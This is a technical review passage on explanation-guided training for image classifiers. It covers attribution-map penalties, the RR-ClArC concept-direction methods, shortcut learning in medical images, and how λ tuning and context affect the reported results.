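In extreme cases, a model's explanation map can change greatly while its behaviour stays almost the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, drastically changed the maps of ImageNet classifiers while accuracy fell by only about two points. An erasing test suggested that an altered network still used much the same pixels as before. Changing the image alone can also alter the map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that barely visible changes to an image can change its map arbitrarily while the output stays about the same.

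Both groups' results show that a map can improve a lot without a large change in the model. But the groups set out to change the maps, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens with ordinary guidance.

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret their findings through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking its goal once people optimise it. Agreement with a mask is meant to indicate that a network uses the right evidence, but training that rewards agreement directly may increase it without changing the evidence the network uses. The results across attribution methods fit this account, since the gains were clearest for the guided map and similar maps.

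However, Goodhart's law applies only if the measure tracked the goal in the first place. Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19, between their models' accuracy and the average plausibility of their explanations. Agreement with human masks may have been a poor measure before anyone optimised it. Better attribution maps could help in that case, whereas a Goodhart effect calls for tests that training does not optimise.

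The experiment also has limits that could make map constraints look weaker than they are:

- The garments, backgrounds and shortcuts were synthetic, and every mask was exact. Real shortcuts may behave differently.
- The only guidance signal was the input gradient, which can be nearly zero for a cue the network uses. R4 and other methods that look beyond the training points might have changed behaviour more.
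- The largest λ was 1, although the invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, far from the rough balance that Ross and colleagues recommend. Small weights were enough for the maps to stop improving, but behaviour might have improved further with larger ones.

The choice of λ may have exaggerated all the accuracy gains. According to the main text, the researchers chose the best of five values by accuracy on the randomised test set and reported accuracy on the same set, but the appendix says they tuned λ on validation data. The best of five independent, equally good results is on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. If that standard deviation were half a point, a loss that had no effect would appear to raise accuracy by about 0.6 points. That matters more for a gain of 1.6 points than for one of 4.8, but it can't explain the gap between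 them, because the researchers chose the best of five values for every loss.

### Cases where constraining the map worked

Penalising an explanation map can almost entirely remove a model's reliance on a shortcut. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) used pictures of clothing with grey patches that indicated the class during training. The original gradient penalty raised test accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained without the patches.

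On digits with the same kind of patch, the penalty raised accuracy to 98.8%, again matching a network trained without patches. But this time the maps improved less than the accuracy did. The highlighted share of the patch fell from 23.1% to zero for the input gradient, from 38.7% to 13.3% for Grad-CAM, and from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the network still relied on the wrong reasons. Given the network's accuracy, it seems more likely that much of the remaining highlighting was an error in the maps. Adding a Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM share to 3.1% but did not raise accuracy.

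Other results also suggest that map constraints are not always cosmetic. The certified version of R4 largely overcame the patches in Decoy MNIST, and guiding a network's final layer helped on Waterbirds with only 48 boxes. In the VisFIS experiments, alignment alone raised accuracy under distribution shift by 4.81 points. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a penalty on maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through every layer. It argues that reducing the flow from the background also reduces the background's influence on the output.

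The results may be mixed partly because the losses scale the map differently. The original penalty uses raw gradients, which a network can shrink by becoming less sensitive to everything, as Heo and colleagues found in their work on perturbations. Dembinsky and colleagues scaled each map, which prevents this, but the network can still lower the penalty by becoming more sensitive to tiny changes in the garment while its response to the patch stays the same. Testing both versions on the same shortcuts would show how much the scaling matters.

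A broader comparison suggests that penalties can work but that changing the data may be better. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested five correction methods on nine datasets. One of them, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to a direction in its internal features that represents the shortcut. With correct shortcut labels, it raised average accuracy across groups on eight datasets. In one version of the smiling-faces data, where the shortcut was a watermark, worst-group accuracy rose from 1.0% to 65.4%.

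A method that generates counterexample images had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But it had help from a classifier trained on balanced data, which judged the generated images in place of a human expert.

### Choosing λ with too few exceptions

The tuning problem in GALS, where validation accuracy can favour weak guidance, affects other correction methods too. Researchers usually avoid it by using data that most users wouldn't have. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that all the methods it compares use group labels to choose the final model, even those that train without them. Viviano and colleagues chose their settings on validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test set.

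Delzer and Bender tried a harder and more realistic setting. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two of the validation images in each of the smallest groups. They chose models by the average of the accuracies on four groups. Getting one more image right in a group of two raises this average by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point in a group of 98.

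Luck therefore plays a large part. A model that is right on half of a small group has a 25% chance of getting both validation images right. If someone tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one gets both right and so appears to have overcome the shortcut.

Model selection did not always find the best settings in these experiments. One method removes the shortcut's direction from the features at a chosen layer. In a dataset of blond and non-blond people, using the first layer gave the best validation accuracy, but using the sixth gave the best test accuracy. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the selected model scored 76.6%, while a model with one different setting scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC was especially hard to tune. The search for its λ ran from 0.1 to 10 million, and small changes to its settings sometimes had drastic effects.

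Someone who already has object masks could swap backgrounds between classes to make more images that break the correlation, then use those images to choose λ. The altered images might look unnatural, and swapping backgrounds wouldn't remove a tint that also covers the object.

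## Which shortcuts cannot be corrected by pointing at a place?

A mask gives each pixel one value, so it can separate a shortcut from the real evidence only if the two occupy different pixels. Petryk and colleagues build this assumption into their problem definition, which gives every image a hidden map that is 1 where a pixel is informative for the task and 0 elsewhere. Their own counterexample is an age classifier trained on photographs in which age is correlated with race. Wrinkles and skin tone are in the same pixels, so an outline of the face marks both as relevant.

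When two features occupy the same pixels, a mask can't always penalise the intended one more. For example, a wrinkle makes one of two neighbouring pixels, p and q, darker than the other, so a classifier could detect it from p − q, which has gradients of 1 and −1. Another classifier could measure skin tone from the average, (p + q)/2, which has gradients of ½ and ½. Under the squared gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, any mask that covers either pixel penalises the wrinkle classifier four times as much as the skin-tone classifier, so no choice of mask can penalise the skin-tone classifier more.

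The two classifiers do differ when both pixels brighten by the same amount, because the wrinkle score stays the same and the skin-tone score rises. A penalty on the response to this brightening would separate them, but it applies to a direction of change instead of a place in the image.

Medical images have many shortcuts of this kind. Delzer and Bender used microscope images from two hospitals, some of healthy tissue and some of tissue containing breast cancer metastases. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's are more purple. If one hospital mainly screens healthy people and the other treats cancer patients, the tint predicts cancer, and it covers every cell that a pathologist would need to examine. Scanners can add similar shifts in brightness. A background texture and a colour cast may also overlap across a whole image, in which case a map of the pixels the network relies on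 can't show which of the two it uses.

In the researchers' images of ovarian follicles, the shortcut is the size of the follicle. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are also usually larger. Classifying by size alone would be right for 1,235 of the 1,507 images, or 82%. The researchers had already covered the tissue around each follicle, but this does not remove the difference in size.

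### Correcting statements about objects

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) moved the correction from pixels to properties of objects. In its first example, a network labelled a coloured zero "nine" because it had the colour of the nines in training. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the zero, which was the correct region. Earlier attempts to correct colour shortcuts in digits needed workarounds, such as penalising single pixels or guiding the network towards outlines.

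Their main test, CLEVR-Hans3, consists of computer-generated scenes in three classes:

- A large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in the test.
- A small metal cube and a small sphere. The sphere is always metal in training but can be rubber in the test.
- A large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no shortcut.

The first part of the model turns an image into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. The second part classifies the scene from the table, and integrated gradients score how much each entry contributed. A user can then correct the entries, for instance by marking "grey" as irrelevant, and a guidance loss compares the scores with the correction. A correction can apply to a single image, a class or the whole dataset.

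The table gives test accuracy in per cent, including for a larger version with seven classes, four of which have shortcuts. All the models scored at least 96% on validation images that contained the shortcuts.

| Model | Feedback | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | None | 70.3 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | Masks of the relevant objects | 70.8 | 89.3 |
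| Table of objects | None | 81.7 | 91.0 |
| Table of objects | Correct properties for each class | 91.3 | 95.0 |

With three classes, masks hardly helped, while feedback on properties added almost 10 points. With seven classes, masks added slightly more than property feedback, so pointing still has some value when a scene contains several objects and only some of them matter. Much of the final accuracy comes from the table itself, before any feedback.

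Stammer and colleagues simulated the user by supplying the true class rules, which is far more than a person who had noticed a shortcut would know. They also tried the single instruction never to use grey. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so the average of the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. Results varied widely between runs, but a rule that is correct for every class can evidently still reduce accuracy on some of them.

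The approach depends on a table that has a column for the shortcut. Stammer and colleagues pretrained the first part of their model on scenes with labelled properties. A hospital would need X-rays labelled in a similar way, and the table would lack any property that nobody thought to label.

### Finding a direction inside the network

Another approach uses the network's internal features. Each layer turns an image into a list of activations, which can be treated as a point in *activation space*. A concept such as "brighter than usual" may correspond to a direction in that space. CRAYON's neuron version removes whole neurons, but a concept is often spread over many of them. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) ranked skin images by how likely they were to contain a band-aid. In one layer of a VGG16 network, a direction ranked the images perfectly, with an average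 precision of 1.00, while the best single neuron reached 0.29.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, compute the direction from images labelled as having the unwanted concept (t = 1) or not (t = 0):

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, and the bars mark averages. The result points from the average image without the concept to the average image with it. A more common method trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets and uses its weights as the direction, but the weights that separate two sets best need not point from one to the other. The researchers added a shortcut to images and measured how the activations moved. The average movement had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with this direction, compared with less than 0.6 with the classifiers' directions.

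The guidance loss of their method, RR-ClArC, which Delzer and Bender later tested, is the squared sensitivity of the output to that direction:

L_guide = (∇ₐ f̃(a(x)) · h)²

f̃ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. Training leaves the earlier layers unchanged, since otherwise the concept could move to a different direction.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and brightening an image moves them by (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, this direction is h = (0.6, 0.8). If the class score weights the activations by (1, 0.5), its sensitivity along h is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the penalty is 1. With weights of (0.8, −0.6), the sensitivity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Brightening raises the first score by 5 and leaves the second unchanged. The second score can still use both activations because the penalty only rules out sensitivity to their combination along h.

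Two older methods in the ClArC family change the activations instead. P-ClArC replaces the component of every image's activations along h with the average for images without the concept, and needs no further training. A-ClArC adds the concept to the activations of all the training images, so that the concept no longer distinguishes the classes, and then retrains the later layers.

P-ClArC can also remove real evidence. If a disease moves the activations by (2, 1), the first score rises by 2.5. Removing the part along h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which raises the score by only 0.5. Retraining could find the weights (0.8, −0.6), with which the disease raises the score by 1 and brightness has no effect. P-ClArC keeps the old weights, so it loses most of the signal.

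### Results on medical images

Dreyer and colleagues trained networks to classify children into five age bands from hand X-rays. They brightened some training images from one age band, then tested the networks on normal images and on a set in which they had brightened every image. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | VGG-16, normal | VGG-16, brightened | EfficientNet-B0, normal | EfficientNet-B0, brightened |
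|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 78.8 | 49.8 | 78.2 | 44.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 78.8 | 49.8 | 78.4 | 49.6 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 | 77.4 | 65.2 | 35.1 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 | 69.0 | 78.0 | 54.2 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 | 77.7 | 77.6 | 70.3 |

The input-gradient penalty had little or no effect, as one would expect, because a mask for brightness has to cover the whole image, including the bones. RR-ClArC almost eliminated the problem in VGG-16 and removed most of it in EfficientNet. P-ClArC did just as well on VGG-16 but left EfficientNet worse off than with no correction.

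In another experiment, the shortcut was a barely visible message hidden in the last few bits of each pixel value in skin images. RR-ClArC raised VGG-16's accuracy on images with the message from 34.9% to 57.0%, compared with 42.8% for the input-gradient penalty. RR-ClArC's result was still well below the 74.3% the model scored on clean images, so much of the shortcut's effect remained.

Pahde and colleagues repeated the brightness test with chest X-rays. The task was to detect an enlarged heart, and every brightened training image showed one.

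| Network | Unguided, normal | Unguided, brightened | RR-ClArC, normal | RR-ClArC, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 83% | 53% | 83% | 82% |
| ResNet50 | 81% | 44% | 82% | 79% |
| ViT-B-16, a transformer | 80% | 25% | 80% | 31% |

The two convolutional networks recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. The transformer hardly improved, although its measured sensitivity to the direction fell from 0.38 to zero. With a black circle added to skin images, the sensitivity fell from 1.47 to zero, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. Penalising input gradients with exact masks of the circle raised that accuracy to 59%. For this network, pointing at the shortcut worked better than reducing sensitivity to a direction when the shortcut had a location in the image.

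Guidance in activation space can therefore fail in the same way as guidance on a map. Training reduced the penalised quantity but barely changed the model's behaviour. The direction may not have captured all of the artefact's effect on the activations, or the output may have changed little near the training images but sharply further away, as with the tanh unit for which the input-gradient penalty failed.

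### Entangled concepts and missing comparisons

The loss of real evidence in the two-activation example also happens in practice. When Pahde and colleagues used P-ClArC to reduce VGG16's reliance on the black circle, accuracy on normal skin images fell from 85% to 42%. A reactive version, which edits only the images that appear to contain the artefact, kept accuracy at 84%. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also reports that P-ClArC narrowed the gap between images with and without a shortcut but lowered overall accuracy to an unacceptable level.

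One remedy is to make the directions for different concepts perpendicular, so that removing one doesn't affect the others. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tested this on photographs of faces, where 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others had a timestamp. With the adjusted direction, P-ClArC did well on images with and without timestamps. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) adds a loss that can also pull a network towards directions for clinically meaningful concepts, and reports better performance under distribution shift in classifying diabetic eye disease. Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning a bad strategy needn't teach a good one, and a loss of this kind may help with that.

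These methods replace masks with a yes-or-no label for each image, but the direction should come from images of one class, some with the concept and some without. A direction taken from purple images of cancer and pink images of healthy tissue would mix the tint with the cancer. As Delzer and Bender point out, the ClArC methods therefore can't be used when the correlation is perfect. In Waterbirds-100%, for example, no waterbird appears on land, so there is nothing to compare within the class. A developer can make the missing images by editing existing ones if the concept is brightness, but this would be much harder for race or follicle size.

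### When the surroundings are part of the evidence

The opposite mistake is to remove context that the model needs. Sauter and colleagues looked for cases where people need context, using six photographs that each showed a real or toy car. Participants first saw only the car, cropped to its box. They answered "real", "toy" or "unsure" and said whether the object or its context had mainly informed their answer. Then they saw the whole photograph and answered both questions again.

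Participants changed their answer 99 times after seeing the whole photograph, and about 80% of those changes were from wrong to right. Accuracy improved consistently across the six images. Participants named the object alone as the main reason for their decision only 24% of the time.

The paper reports "110 responses" without making clear whether these were people or individual answers. People changed 15% of their answers if 110 people each judged all six images, or 90% if there were 110 answers in all.

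The survey also can't show how often context matters in general. The researchers chose the six images because they expected context to help, and cropping a car removes the best clue to its size. Everyone saw the crop first, so some of the improvement could come from taking a second look. Sauter and colleagues acknowledge that the small numbers of images and participants could bias the results. Still, six well-chosen examples are enough to refute the claim that the object alone is always sufficient. They don't show that guidance makes a network worse at such tasks, because the survey didn't test any networks.

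### Deciding which context to keep

Whether context is useful depends on where people will use the model. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have pneumonia than patients at the NIH. A model used only at those two hospitals could reasonably rely on that difference while the rates stayed the same, but the same cue was useless in Indiana.

Some context predicts the label reliably but is still unsuitable for a model to use. Skin markings appear more often beside malignant lesions, probably because dermatologists mark the lesions that worry them. That correlation could hold in every clinic, but a model that relied on it would be repeating the doctor's suspicion and would not help with a lesion that no doctor had examined. Similarly, pacemakers are more common in people with enlarged hearts, but a patient whose enlarged heart is undiagnosed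 is unlikely to have one.

The same cue can also be a shortcut for one class and evidence for another. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Removing the timestamp's direction for all classes lowered accuracy on related classes such as digital clocks. Penalising the direction only in the score for "tench" avoided that loss, but required someone to know that digits are relevant to recognising a clock and not a fish.

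Software can suggest what to examine, for example by grouping images on which the network behaves unusually. But Pahde and colleagues warn that unusual behaviour may be a valid but rarely needed medical strategy, so they leave people to decide whether it is a shortcut, ideally developers and domain experts together. The experts should include someone who knows where the model will be used. A dermatologist can explain what a skin marker means, but may not know whether patients will have seen a doctor before the model examines their photographs.
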